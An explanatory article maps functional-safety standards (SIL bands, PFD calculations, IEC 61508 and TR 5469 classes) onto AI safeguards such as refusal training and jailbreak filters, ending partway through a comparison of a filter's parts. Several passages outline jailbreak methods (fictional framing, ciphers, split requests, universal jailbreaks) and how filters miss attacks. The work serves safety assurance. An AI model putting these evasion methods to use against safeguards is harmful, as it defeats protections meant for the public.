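# Safety integrity levels and failure-on-demand targets for AI safeguards

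## What do a safety integrity level and a probability of failure on demand measure?

Functional safety is the branch of engineering concerned with systems that act to prevent an accident once a dangerous situation has begun, such as a valve that shuts off the flow when pressure gets too high or signalling that keeps a train out of an occupied stretch of track. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) first published the field's main standard, IEC 61508, in 1998. The standard sorts protective functions into four bands of required reliability, called safety integrity levels (SIL 1 to SIL 4). Each level has a maximum probability of failure on demand (PFD), which is the probability that the function fails when a dangerous situation requires it. A companion standard, IEC 61511, applies the same scheme to the process industry, which includes refineries and chemical plants.

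The scheme grew partly out of a dispute about software. *Functional Safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a course text from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, recounts that before the 1980s plants ran their protective logic on simple electromechanical relays. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers doubted that they belonged in safety systems, partly because a software fault could stay hidden for a long time until a particular operating condition triggered it. IEC 61508 set out the conditions under which industry would trust these controllers.

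AI developers now rely on similar protective measures. They train language models to refuse dangerous requests, and they run filters that block harmful questions and answers. Whether such a measure could be given a PFD depends first on what the number means in the plants where engineers already use it.

### A valve that shuts on overpressure

In a tank that separates gas from liquid, for example, a control system holds the pressure steady by adjusting an outlet valve. If that valve closes by mistake, gas keeps flowing in, the pressure rises, and the tank may burst. To guard against this, engineers add a separate system with a pressure sensor, a safety controller, and a shutdown valve on the inlet. When the sensor reads above a set limit (the trip point), the controller closes the shutdown valve. Engineers call this automatic shutdown a trip. The sensor, controller, and valve together carry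 out one safety function, which is an action that brings a system to a safe state when a hazardous condition arises.

A demand is an event that requires the function to act, here a rise in pressure past the limit. On most days there is no demand, and the valve stays open.

One of the two ways the function can fail is a dangerous failure, which leaves it unable to act on a demand. The obvious example is a valve stuck open, but Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, also lists a valve that closes too slowly and one that leaks after it has closed. Whether a slow or leaky valve has failed, and therefore what a failure rate means, depends on a specification written beforehand. IEC 61511 requires the plant's specification to define the safe state, the response time, the criteria for successful operation (such as an allowed leakage rate), and the assumed sources and rate of demands.

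The opposite error is a spurious trip, in which the valve closes although the pressure was fine. This stops production but doesn't directly hurt anyone. The PFD doesn't count spurious trips, so even a valve welded shut would have a PFD of zero. The specification therefore has to cap the rate of spurious trips as well.

### The four bands

The bands below apply to functions that rarely face a demand. The risk reduction factor is 1 divided by the PFD, so a function that fails once in 200 demands cuts accident frequency by a factor of 200.

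| Level | PFD (average) | Risk reduction factor |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to below 0.1 | above 10, up to 100 |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to below 0.01 | above 100, up to 1,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to below 0.001 | above 1,000, up to 10,000 |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to below 0.0001 | above 10,000, up to 100,000 |

Each step up in level lowers the allowed probability of failure by a factor of ten. A function that fails more than one time in ten earns no level. The draft third edition of IEC 61508's first part, reproduced in iTeh Standards' *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps a floor of 0.00001 on the probability of failure for any single safety system, on the grounds that this is about the best that relatively complex equipment can currently achieve. According to Lundteigen, some industries exclude SIL 4 as unrealistic to build and operate,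 while railway signalling depends on it because railways have few other systems to help reduce the risk.

A level applies to a safety function, not to a piece of equipment. Manufacturers sell valves and controllers with SIL certificates, but the certificate only supports using the device in a function of that level. The same valve can be part of a SIL 1 function in one plant and a SIL 2 function in another.

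### Setting the target

The required level follows from how often trouble starts and how often the plant can accept that it ends badly. Suppose that the tank sees 0.1 overpressure events a year, one every ten years, and that its owner will tolerate 0.0005 accidents a year, one every 2,000 years. (Both numbers are invented.) Suppose also that every overpressure event without protection ends in an accident. Then:

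- required PFD = tolerable accidents per year / demands per year = 0.0005 / 0.1 = 0.005
- required risk reduction factor = 1 / 0.005 = 200
- 0.005 lies between 0.001 and 0.01, so the function needs SIL 2.

The division is easy, but getting its inputs right is hard. If only one overpressure event in ten would burst the tank, the same owner could accept a PFD of 0.05, which is SIL 1. Analysts account for such conditions in a procedure called layers of protection analysis. They multiply the frequency of each cause of an accident by the failure probabilities of whatever could keep it from leading to the accident, then add up the results for all causes and compare the sum with the criterion. In Lundteigen's example, the existing protection left one tank accident expected every 833 years, against a limit of one in 10,000 years. Adding a function with a PFD of 0.05 reduced this to one in 16,667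 years. Analysts may credit the ordinary control system with reducing the frequency by a factor of ten at most, since it would be odd to credit it with more than the weakest function that qualifies for a SIL.

The tolerable frequency behind a SIL is a judgement about acceptable harm, which no reliability test can supply. Authorities, companies or whole sectors make that judgement. The draft standard that iTeh Standards reproduces offers a framework and example methods, but it does not set a level for any particular function or prescribe how to determine one. Offshore oil and gas operators often accept the loss of a main safety function, such as an escape route, no more than once in 10,000 years, and their limits for individual hazardous events are typically ten times stricter. Lundteigen concedes that any such threshold implies that some deaths are acceptable, however rare.

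Owners may also spread the risk reduction over several measures. If a tank needs its risk reduced by a factor of 2,000, the owner can use one function with a PFD of 0.0005, or combine a function with a PFD of 0.01 with a different device that fails one time in twenty (0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005). Multiplying the two probabilities is valid only if the function and the device fail independently.

### Checking the hardware

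The engineer has to show that the equipment meets the 0.005 target. Engineers usually do this by calculating the probability of failure on demand from failure rates and test intervals, never by staging thousands of overpressure events.

The electronics detect some dangerous failures through self-checks and raise an alarm. Dangerous undetected failures are more troublesome. For example, a valve that normally stands open may seize in that position without any visible change. The fault stays hidden until the next demand or the next proof test, a scheduled inspection in which technicians operate the function to see whether it works. The longer the gap between tests, the longer the fault can go unnoticed.

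Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, derive the standard formula from this picture. Let λ be the rate of dangerous undetected failures per hour and τ the test interval in hours. If failures strike at a constant rate, the probability that the valve is already dead at time t after a test is 1 − e^(−λt), which is close to λt when λt is small. It starts at zero after each test and climbs to about λτ just before the next one, so its average over the interval is half of that:

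PFDavg = λ × τ / 2

The example uses a single valve with a rate of 0.000002 failures per hour, tested once a year, or every 8,760 hours. Its PFD is 0.000002 × 8,760 / 2 = 0.00876, which falls inside the SIL 2 band but misses the target of 0.005. The risk reduction factor is only 114, and the tank would have 0.000876 accidents a year when its owner tolerates 0.0005. Because each SIL band spans a factor of ten, a function can meet its SIL and still allow nearly twice the tolerable number of accidents. A specification that requires only "SIL 2", without the 0.005 target, would accept this valve.

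Testing every six months halves the interval, which halves the probability of failure on demand to 0.000002 × 4,380 / 2 = 0.00438. This is a risk reduction factor of 228, which meets the target. The valve itself is unchanged, so the improvement comes entirely from finding failed valves sooner.

Lundteigen and Rausand interpret PFDavg in two ways: as the average probability that the function cannot respond, and as the average share of the test interval during which it is down. They add that it does not depend on the demand rate. With yearly testing, the component has a hidden failure about once in 57 years and is then down for half a year on average. Averaged over all years, that is about 77 hours of downtime per year, or 0.876% of the time. The industrial PFD is therefore a fraction of time, and it equals the fraction of demands on which the function fails only if demands arrive independently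 of the valve's state. This is generally true of demands caused by gas pressure, so the assumption rarely causes trouble in a plant and is easy to overlook.

A real safety function has more parts than one valve, so the engineer adds the PFDs of the sensor, controller and valve. The 61508 Association's *SIL Calculations* (2024), training material from an industry group, calculates this sum for a high-pressure trip with three pressure transmitters, duplicated or triplicated electronics and two shutdown valves, all tested yearly. The total PFD is 0.00129, a risk reduction factor of 777. The valves contribute about four fifths of the total PFD and the electronics almost none.

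That first total assumes that proof tests find every fault. Technicians who stroke the valve will notice if it does not close, but without a leak test they will miss internal leakage, which makes up 15% of valve failures in the data the group uses. Faults that the tests miss remain until somebody overhauls or replaces the equipment. If the tests find 85% of valve faults, 90% of transmitter faults and 98% of electronics faults, and the group allows more cautiously for faults that hit several channels at once, the factor for the same hardware drops from 777 to 295.

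The choice of calculation method affects a PFD far less than the failure rates and the quality of the tests do. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) reports very similar results from fault trees, Markov models, simulated Petri nets and simple approximate equations applied to the same case study. The failure rates and test quality are therefore the first things to check when a claimed PFD seems doubtful.

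### When demands come often

The PFD table applies to low-demand mode, in which a function faces no more than about one demand a year on average. Sources disagree on whether a rate of exactly one a year counts as low demand. Above that rate a function is in high-demand mode, and if it works all the time as part of normal operation, as railway signalling does, it is in continuous mode. For both of these modes, the standard limits dangerous failures per hour instead of the probability of failure per demand. The last column below simply converts those limits into years.

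| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | About one failure every |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.000001 to below 0.00001 | 11 to 114 years |
| SIL 2 | 0.0000001 to below 0.000001 | 114 to 1,140 years |
| SIL 3 | 0.00000001 to below 0.0000001 | 1,140 to 11,400 years |
| SIL 4 | 0.000000001 to below 0.00000001 | 11,400 to 114,000 years |

The switch is needed because, when demands are frequent, a failed valve meets one before the next proof test. If the overpressure trip met a demand every week (again an invented figure), a valve that seized on Monday would cause an accident within days, long before a technician tested it. The accident rate is then roughly the failure rate of the valve, 0.000002 per hour or one in 57 years, however many demands there are. Multiplying 52 demands a year by a PFD of 0.00876 would wrongly give an accident about every two years, because that calculation assumes the plant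 keeps running for months with a valve whose failure an accident has already revealed.

The two tables roughly agree at the boundary between modes, because their limits differ by a factor of 10,000 and a year has 8,760 hours. But the argument for the second table depends on the first failure on demand revealing the fault and on somebody then repairing it. An AI filter may let a harmful answer through without any sign of failure, so the choice of mode for it is less obvious than its volume of traffic would suggest.

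### Random and systematic failure

The calculations so far cover only random hardware failure. Nobody can predict when a particular part will corrode, wear out or break, but the failure rate across many similar parts is fairly stable, so an engineer can look up λ in a data handbook.

A systematic failure, by contrast, comes from a fault introduced by a mistake in specification, design, installation or use. Lundteigen mentions a shutdown valve whose actuator is too weak to close it under real operating conditions, and a level sensor whose measuring principle does not suit the liquid in the tank. Even in perfect repair, such a valve will fail whenever the triggering conditions occur, and so will a second valve of the same design beside it. Software faults are also systematic, since code does not wear out and an error such as a wrong trip point is present from the start.

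No handbook lists a rate for mistakes of this sort, and the draft that iTeh Standards reproduces acknowledges that the probability of systematic failures cannot in general be quantified. The draft still lets engineers treat a function's target figure as achieved if the work has met all the requirements of the standard. Those requirements cover how people specify, design, review, test and modify the system, and they get stricter with each level. Lundteigen therefore describes the level as a way to grade the effort that goes into architecture, software, procedures and tools, alongside the PFD, which covers only what can be calculated.

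A claim of SIL 2 with a PFD of 0.005 therefore combines a calculation about wear and breakage with a judgement, backed by evidence about the development process, that design errors add a negligible amount. The PFD is not a count of failures in service from all causes, though it is easy to misread as one. The calculation covers much of what can go wrong with a valve controlled by simple logic, but a claim about a product made almost entirely of software depends almost entirely on the judgement. What evidence could support that judgement is a separate and harder question.

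### What the two standards cover

IEC 61508 is the general standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems in any sector, and individual industries have based their own versions on it. Compliance means following the first four of its seven parts. Part 1 sets the general requirements, including the SIL tables, Part 2 covers hardware, Part 3 covers software and Part 4 gives definitions. Parts 5 to 7 give guidance and worked methods that engineers may replace with others. Manufacturers are the standard's main users, because a certificate under IEC 61508 lets them sell the same pressure transmitter to many industries.

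IEC 61511 is for the companies that buy the transmitter. It covers how plant owners and their engineering contractors should assemble certified or well-proven devices into safety functions, and how they should operate, test and modify those functions over decades. Because the standard applies for the plant's whole life, the owner must also recalculate the PFD from the failures that actually occur.

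Sales catalogues give both standards recent dates, which can mislead. "IEC 61511:2026 SER", which IEC (2026) lists as published on 13 February 2026, changed no requirement. It is a discounted pack of existing documents: the main requirements from 2016 with their 2017 amendment, two guidance parts also from 2016, and technical reports from 2018 and 2020. IEC (2024) offered a pack of the same five items two years earlier. That pack had 1,411 pages, as does the new one according to VDE Verlag's *IEC 61511:2026 SER* (2026), a German bookseller's entry.

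The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010 and is about to be replaced. Albania's standards directorate (DPS) lists the final text of the new hardware part as received or registered for approval on 29 May 2026 (*IEC 61508-2 ED3*), and that of the software part on 1 June (*IEC 61508-3 ED3*). The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the third edition.

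### The vocabulary of AI safeguards

An AI safeguard is a measure that stops an AI system from giving harmful help, such as instructions for making a nerve agent. Language model developers depend mostly on two safeguards.

To train a model to refuse, the developer shows it examples of dangerous requests answered with a polite refusal, or rewards it for refusing, until it declines similar requests on its own. The refusals come from the same network that writes poems and fixes code, not from a separate component, so any later training can change the refusals as well as the model's other abilities.

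A filter, or classifier, is a separate model that reads the user's request, the main model's answer, or both, and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. Some filters are probes, which are small classifiers that read the main model's internal activity instead of its text. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks the exchange. This closely resembles the overpressure trip. The classifier is the sensor, the threshold is the trip point, and blocking the answer is equivalent to shutting the valve. Trained refusal has no such separable parts, so it is harder to say where a proof test would begin.

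A jailbreak is an input that gets past the safeguards. The user might wrap the request in a fictional story, write it in a cipher, or split it into innocent-looking pieces over several messages. Some attackers use a program to search for strings of characters that work. In plant terms, a jailbreak is the triggering condition of a systematic failure, but one that people deliberately look for.

Most jailbreaks work on only some requests. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most or all harmful requests in a domain, such as a fixed block of text that a user can paste in front of any question about biological weapons. Developers fear these more because once one person finds the method, anyone can reuse it.

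Testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test set that get past the safeguards. This rate depends heavily on how successes are counted. Suppose testers try 40 harmful requests 10 times each, and 12 of the 400 attempts succeed, each on a different request. The attack success rate is 3% per attempt but 30% per request, because 12 of the 40 requests eventually got a harmful answer. The rate also depends on the choice of attacks and on the judge who decides whether an answer was truly harmful or only sounded harmful. A 3% attack success rate can't be read as a PFD of 0.03, which would correspond to SIL 1, because the testers chose the 400 attempts themselves and no evidence yet links those attempts to the demands that the system meets in use.

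A false refusal is the AI equivalent of a spurious trip, in which the system turns away a harmless request, such as a nurse's question about a lethal dose. Even a low rate can affect many requests. A filter that wrongly blocks one harmless request in a thousand, on a service that receives ten million harmless requests a day (both numbers invented), turns away 10,000 of them daily. Lowering the filter's threshold for blocking catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones, so a developer can reach almost any target for attack success rate by accepting enough false refusals. A failure figure for a filter is therefore informative only alongside the false refusal rate at the same threshold.

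## What evidence do the standards ask for, and do they admit machine learning?

The tank's shutdown valve, tested every six months, has a calculated PFD of 0.00438, which meets the owner's target, but that alone does not qualify the function for SIL 2. IEC 61508 also requires engineers to show that the hardware meets architectural constraints, which cap the level according to its redundancy and how its parts tend to fail, and to show systematic capability, a graded judgement that design errors are rare enough. The draft of the new hardware part (IEC, 2025) gives each of these tests its own clause. The function gets the lowest level that any of them allows.

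For an AI filter, most of the weight falls on systematic capability, since a jailbreak works on a server in perfect order.

### Redundancy and safe failures

Because a PFD depends so heavily on the failure rates that go into it, the architectural constraints limit how high a level it can support. They depend on two properties of the hardware. Hardware fault tolerance is the number of faults that a subsystem can suffer and still act. A single shutdown valve has a tolerance of 0, and two valves in a row, either of which can stop the flow, have a tolerance of 1. The safe failure fraction is the share of all failures that either push the system into its safe state or trigger an alarm through automatic self-checks:

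safe failure fraction = (safe failures + detected dangerous failures) / (safe failures + all dangerous failures)

The 2010 edition of IEC 61508-2 uses the two together to cap the safety integrity level. The cap is stricter for complex parts, such as microprocessors, than for simple parts whose failure modes engineers fully understand, such as most valves.

| Safe failure fraction | Simple part, tolerance 0 | Simple part, tolerance 1 | Complex part, tolerance 0 | Complex part, tolerance 1 |
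|---|---|---|---|---|
| below 60% | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | not allowed | SIL 1 |
| 60% to below 90% | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 1 | SIL 2 |
| 90% to below 99% | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 |
| 99% or more | SIL 3 | SIL 4 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |

The tank's valve has 0.000002 dangerous undetected failures per hour. Suppose it also has 0.000001 safe failures per hour (an invented figure) and no self-checks. Its safe failure fraction is then 0.000001 / 0.000003, or 33%, so on its own it can support only SIL 1, whatever its PFD. Adding a second valve would raise the limit to SIL 2. So would a self-check that caught 40% of the dangerous failures, because the fraction would then be 0.0000018 / 0.000003, exactly the 60% needed.

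Engineers with good failure data from the field can avoid this table. The 2010 edition offers an alternative that drops the safe failure fraction and sets a minimum fault tolerance for each level, and the current IEC 61511 takes a similar approach for process plants. Under these rules a single valve can serve a low-demand SIL 2 function, so the tank's owner might not need the second valve.

Neither version helps much with a filter, because running copies of it on duplicate servers protects against a server failure but not against a jailbreak that gets past every copy.

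### Why software gets no failure rate

The formula λ × τ / 2 applies to a part that works at first and fails at an unpredictable time. If a programmer enters the wrong trip point, the controller is faulty from the start, and a technician learns nothing new about it by running the same proof test twice as often.

Software failure can reasonably be given a probability, because the conditions that trigger a bug may arrive unpredictably even though the bug itself is fixed. *The Contribution of XAI for the Safe Development and Certification of AI* (2024) notes that engineers who follow IEC 61508 do not have to estimate this probability and instead apply prescribed methods.

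IEC 61508-3, the software part, lists those methods for each stage of development and grades them by level. A few entries from the 2010 edition give the flavour:

| Method | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal (mathematical) methods for the specification | no recommendation | recommended | recommended | highly recommended |
| Tests that execute every statement in the code | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
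| Tests that execute every branch in the code | recommended | recommended | highly recommended | highly recommended |
| AI for correcting faults | no recommendation | not recommended | not recommended | not recommended |

A team may skip a highly recommended method but must justify the omission to the assessor. According to iTeh Standards' listing, the draft third edition of the software part keeps the guide to selecting methods as a mandatory annex.

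The last row of the table covers programs that use AI to correct faults. It does not address a classifier trained beforehand and then frozen, though it is sometimes read as a ban on machine learning. *AI at work* (2021), a paper on technical standards for workplace AI, cites the row's neutral entry for SIL 1 and notes that the standard otherwise does not account for the peculiarities of AI, let alone of systems that learn.

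Some of the other methods are of little use for neural networks. Executing every statement is a demanding test for a controller full of "if" conditions, because each may hide an error that only a rare input would expose. A neural network mostly multiplies large tables of numbers, so a single input runs nearly all of its code. A team could report nearly complete statement coverage after one harmless request and still know almost nothing about which jailbreaks get through.

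The record-keeping rules transfer better. IEC's draft hardware part requires project files that include the safety analyses, design documents, test plans and results, and every tool the team used to create or test the system, each with unique identification. For a filter, the files would presumably also have to include the training data, the instructions given to its labellers, and the training code. The draft of Part 1 that iTeh Standards reproduces also adds minimum levels of independence for those who verify, validate, audit and assess the work. Any developer could adopt these rules today without settling whether its filter deserves a safety integrity level.

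### Routes to systematic capability

The result is a grade from SC 1 to SC 4. It measures confidence that an element, such as a controller or a piece of software, is free enough of systematic faults for a function of the matching SIL, provided that users follow the manufacturer's safety manual. Because people often confuse this grade with the SIL, which applies to the whole function, the third edition lists a clearer separation of the two among its main changes.

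The 2010 edition offers three routes to a grade. On Route 1S, the team builds the element from the start with the methods prescribed for that grade. Route 3S is for existing software developed under other rules. An assessor reconstructs the missing evidence from whatever specifications, test records and analyses are available.

Route 2S, called proven in use, relies on operating history and is open only to an element with a clearly restricted and specified function. The applicant must use records of one specific configuration to show that dangerous systematic faults are unlikely, and must add suitability analysis and tests. Past conditions of use must closely match the new ones, and the applicant must analyze the effects of any difference. The history counts only if people noticed and reported the failures. The number of failure-free demands required rises steeply with the safety integrity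 level.

The developer of a filter that has screened many millions of conversations would still have trouble meeting each of these conditions. The developer retrains the filter when new jailbreaks appear, and each retrained version is a new configuration with no operating history. The model behind the filter also changes, which changes the kinds of answers the filter has to judge. The most serious problem is that a missed jailbreak may leave no sign, so a log may show no failures only because nobody looked for them.

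The third edition makes more provision for reusing existing software. Its software part incorporates a separate 2016 specification on such reuse and extends the requirements to SC 3 and SC 4, according to DPS's listing. It also adds requirements on regression testing, which means repeating old tests after a change to check that nothing has broken. These requirements would strongly affect a filter that its developer updates every few weeks.

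### Does a good process produce a low failure rate?

Once a team has met every requirement for SIL 3, the owner may treat the whole function, software included, as failing less than once in 1,000 demands. Felix Redmill, a British safety consultant, objected to this inference in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels* (2000), on the grounds that following a prescribed process shows how people worked but not that the product achieved a particular failure rate.

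Each step up in safety integrity level cuts the permitted probability of failure by a factor of ten, while the software tables change "recommended" to "highly recommended" for methods such as branch testing. The tables give no reason why that change should reduce the probability of failure by a factor of ten rather than three or a hundred. Two teams could also use the same methods with very different skill and receive the same grade.

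The draft third edition comes close to a reply, because it does not claim that the methods' effect has been measured. The text that iTeh Standards reproduces bases the requirements on industrial experience and judgement. Treating the target as achieved is then a convention for when engineers may stop asking for more evidence. A defender can add that this convention is better than the alternatives, because careful specification and review do remove faults, and for the highest levels no project could run enough realistic tests to measure the failure rate directly.

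Redmill is right about the logic, but the reply is still reasonable for shutdown controllers. Engineers have decades of experience with small programs that compare a reading with a limit, and IEC 61511 requires a plant owner who finds more failures than expected to revise the PFD. The convention depends on that experience. Nobody has comparable experience of which training methods produce filters that meet SIL 2 in use, so a list of approved methods for neural networks would have much less to justify it when it was first published.

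### The AI technology classes of TR 5469

The committees' first attempt at this problem was TR 5469 (ISO/IEC, 2024), a technical report on AI and functional safety that offers explanation and advice but sets no binding requirements. TR 5469 states that mature functional safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. According to the report, the usual methods fit AI badly because a learned function takes its behaviour largely from data, rather than from a written specification as in conventional software.

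The report sorts AI technology into three classes:

- **Class I**: a team can develop and review the technology under existing functional safety standards.
- **Class II**: existing standards are not sufficient, but the team can identify additional requirements and methods that give the necessary risk reduction.
- **Class III**: existing standards do not work, and no known methods can establish the properties that the application needs.

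"Properties" in the report are the qualities that a safety system must have to be dependable, and engineers choose them case by case. This approach has some precedent in IEC 61508-3, which has an annex that links each method to the properties it is meant to secure, such as a complete and unambiguous specification. Engineers who cannot use a listed method can try to secure the same property in another way, and an argument for class II would consist largely of such substitutions.

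The parts of a single system can belong to different classes. In the report's example, a neural network's low-level C++ libraries, which a team can review like any other code, are class I, but the deep learning model that runs on them is more likely class II or III. Similarly, a jailbreak filter's server software and the code that compares a score with a threshold could be class I, but the trained network that produces the score would more likely be class II or III.

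A developer could make a reasonable case for class II. The filter has a narrow job and a simple output, its weights stay fixed between releases, and the developer can add adversarial tests, monitoring and outside review to the ordinary methods. One obstacle is that no theory predicts which strings of text will get a language model to explain how to make a nerve agent, whereas ISO/IEC regards compatibility with functional safety as demonstrated for some applications where physics supplies a transparent and sufficiently complete model. The report also lists vague specifications and security among the factors that weigh most in the classification, and a jailbreak filter does poorly on both.

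The class also seems to depend on how much the filter has to reduce risk, because the definition of class II refers to "the necessary risk reduction". The same network could then be class II where a PFD of 0.1 is enough and class III where the target is 0.001. For a jailbreak filter, class II looks defensible only for targets near 0.1. It is hard to name a set of methods that would establish the properties needed for SIL 3.

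Retraining also undermines the evidence for a system's integrity, because as the system keeps improving through learning, its behaviour drifts away from that of the version the team tested. The report adds that more examples of familiar cases can steer a model away from rare but critical ones. A filter retrained on last month's jailbreaks could get worse at recognising an unusual request that it used to block.

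### What role the AI plays

TR 5469 combines the class with a usage level, which describes how directly the AI is involved in the safety decision. At level A1, the AI is inside the safety system and can make the system's decisions automatically. At A2, it is inside the system but cannot make those decisions automatically, for example because it only helps with diagnostics. Levels B1 and B2 cover AI used only during the system's development. At level C, the AI is outside the safety function but can affect it indirectly, and at level D, strict separation prevents any effect.

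A filter that blocks answers on its own is clearly level A1, but trained refusal is harder to classify. It might fall under level C, because one of the report's examples of that level is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system, and refusals lower the number of harmful answers that reach an output filter. However, level C suits extra risk reduction only if the overall risk stays acceptable when the extra measure fails. A developer that needs the refusals to reach its target would therefore have to treat them as part of the safety function, at level A1.

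Engineers in other fields often avoid the problem by keeping AI out of the safety function. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) describes a system that predicts how leaking hydrogen will spread and shows operators the result. An independent emergency shutdown system, built on a conventional safety controller, carries out the safety function. The AI is therefore at level D, where existing standards are enough and the model may update itself in operation.

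A chatbot developer has no equivalent of that shutdown system. Simple logic can compare a gas reading with a limit, but no comparably simple device can recognise dangerous chemistry advice across languages, ciphers and fiction. Conventional software can cut off a user or take the whole service offline, but at present it relies on another learned model or a person to trigger it.

### The third edition of IEC 61508

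The next edition of the standard will mention AI in its scope for the first time. The 2025 draft of Part 1, as iTeh Standards reproduces it, covers class I software, and class II software when combined with additional requirements in a new technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440. It does not cover class III. Under a note in the draft, engineers can also apply the SIL concept to the hardware that runs software of any class, so the servers behind a class III filter could have their own SIL argument, but it would cover only server failures.

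The draft of Part 3, which IEC circulated for comment through the British standards body, states a broader scope than Part 1, though the narrower scope is probably the intended one. The draft lists all three classes as software it applies to and does not attach the condition about TS 22440 to class II. Taken literally, this would bring class III networks under the software requirements. But the line looks unfinished, since it runs words together and cites different clause numbers than Part 1 does for the same definitions. Part 3 is also meant to be used together with Part 1.

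The final vote closed on 13 November 2026, but IEC (2026) still lists the new edition of Part 1 as in development after that date. The entry's list of changes mentions a clarification on "artificial intelligence" by software technology class, but doesn't indicate where class III ended up. It also limits the requirements connected with AI, human factors and security to the hazard and risk analysis, and otherwise refers readers to outside guidance. Part 1 will therefore not give developers a table of approved training methods.

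DPS lists a separate annex with guidance on "data driven systems" among the changes to Part 3. In IEC 61508 that phrase refers to systems that engineers configure with application data, such as a standard railway controller loaded with the layout of a particular station, not to systems that learn from data.

Most of the content for class II will have to come from TS 22440, which a joint working group of the AI and functional safety committees is writing in several parts. According to ISO/IEC, the proposal for Part 2 covers guidance on AI inside safety functions, on conventional functions that protect AI systems, and on AI as a development tool, with specific details on machine learning and some general remarks on security threats. Part 3 will contain worked examples. ISO/IEC lists Part 3 as a committee draft whose comment period closed on 11 April 2026, so it is still some way from publication.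 The draft of Part 1 therefore makes class II depend on a series that was still unfinished.

No edition of IEC 61508 now in force gives developers a way to claim a safety integrity level for a neural filter. If the final text of the third edition follows the 2025 draft of Part 1, developers will have a way to do so for class II filters but not for class III, so an assessor's classification of the filter would matter more than any test result.

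### Earlier proposals for a SIL for AI

Several researchers tried to connect machine learning to SILs before the standards committees did. Jens Braband and Hendrik Schäbe, who work on railway safety, treat the AI as a black box in *On Safety Assessment of Artificial Intelligence* (2020). The hazard determines the required SIL, as it would for a relay or a conventional program, and using AI does not change it. This is sound, because a nerve agent does the same harm whether or not the filter that failed was difficult to certify.

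The same paper also proposes a way to put a rate on the AI's mistakes. Braband and Schäbe argue that many machine learning models are statistical, so an assessor should expect them to be wrong some of the time and count those errors toward the limit on dangerous random failures. Suppose that a filter has a target PFD of 0.005 and that server faults account for 0.001 of it (both figures invented). That leaves 0.004 for the trained network, which may therefore miss one demand in 250.

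This proposal conflicts with how IEC 61508 classifies failures. A frozen classifier that misses a particular jailbreak will normally miss it again, which the standard defines as a systematic failure. Braband and Schäbe can reply that the inputs still vary at random, so the share of demands that the classifier gets wrong is a real quantity that testers can estimate. They are right if the test inputs come from the same distribution as the demands in service. A camera that looks for obstacles on a railway line may come close to meeting that condition. But a user who has found one jailbreak that gets past a filter can send it a thousand times, and the classifier's error rate on last year's test set then doesn't predict how many of those attempts will succeed.

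Andrew Lohn's *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) raises doubts about both the size and the stability of neural networks' error rates. Lohn found that the networks behind deep learning's celebrated successes, such as image and speech recognition, failed orders of magnitude more often than certified critical systems are typically allowed to, even on inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. Networks have improved a great deal since then, so the comparison needs repeating with current models.

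Lohn's other finding, which has held up better, is that performance fell gradually as inputs became less like the training data. Because there was no sharp boundary between inputs the network could handle and inputs it couldn't, an engineer cannot certify it for the first group and shut the system down for the second. Lohn concludes that developers should test on unfamiliar inputs and design systems that stay safe when the AI component fails. This advice suits jailbreak filters particularly well, because attackers often look for requests unlike anything in the training data.

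Simon Diemert and colleagues, in *Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), stay closer to traditional graded methods. They combine the SIL that the hazard requires with a measure of the AI task's complexity, based on how varied its inputs are and how loosely those inputs determine its outputs. The resulting "AI-SIL" sets how rigorous the AI's development and verification should be. A filter that reads free text in any language would rank high on input variety. The scheme requires no estimate of a failure rate, which makes it easier to apply than an error budget but also means that Redmill's objection applies in full.

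*A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that figures such as an AI agent's rate of unsafe actions can serve as quantitative evidence in a functional safety analysis, but says that the framework is not itself a functional safety standard. An unsafe-action rate could be used for the AI's errors in Braband and Schäbe's argument only if it were a share of the demands that the system meets in use, which a typical attack success rate is not.

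## What would count as a demand and a failure for an AI safeguard?

A failure-on-demand figure is the share of demands on which a safeguard fails, so calculating it requires a count of demands. Counting them takes almost no effort at a chemical plant, where a demand occurs whenever the pressure passes the trip point. On a chat service, the developer has to decide which events are demands, which outcomes are failures, and which version of the system the figure describes.

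Imprecise terms make these decisions harder. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a study of AI "guardrails", questions whether that concept is too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control risk. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, separates terms that AI developers often use interchangeably. A hazard is a condition that can lead to harm, a risk combines the probability and severity of the hazard becoming real, and a failure is a system's inability to perform a required function within specified limits. For a filter, the hazard is a model about to explain how to make a nerve agent, and the failure is the explanation reaching the user. Because the user may never act on it, the calculation must include the chance that a failure leads to an attack as a separate term, like the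 chance that overpressure bursts the tank.

### The parts of the safety function

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, built to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filter's parts match those of the overpressure trip fairly closely.

| Part | Overpressure trip | Filter |
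|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Pressure transmitter | A probe on the main model's internal activity, plus a separate classifier for exchanges with a high probe score |
| Decision logic | Compares the reading with the trip point | Compares a weighted sum of the two scores with a threshold |
| Action | Closes the inlet valve | Blocks the rest of the answer |
| Safe state | No gas flows in | The user gets no dangerous help |

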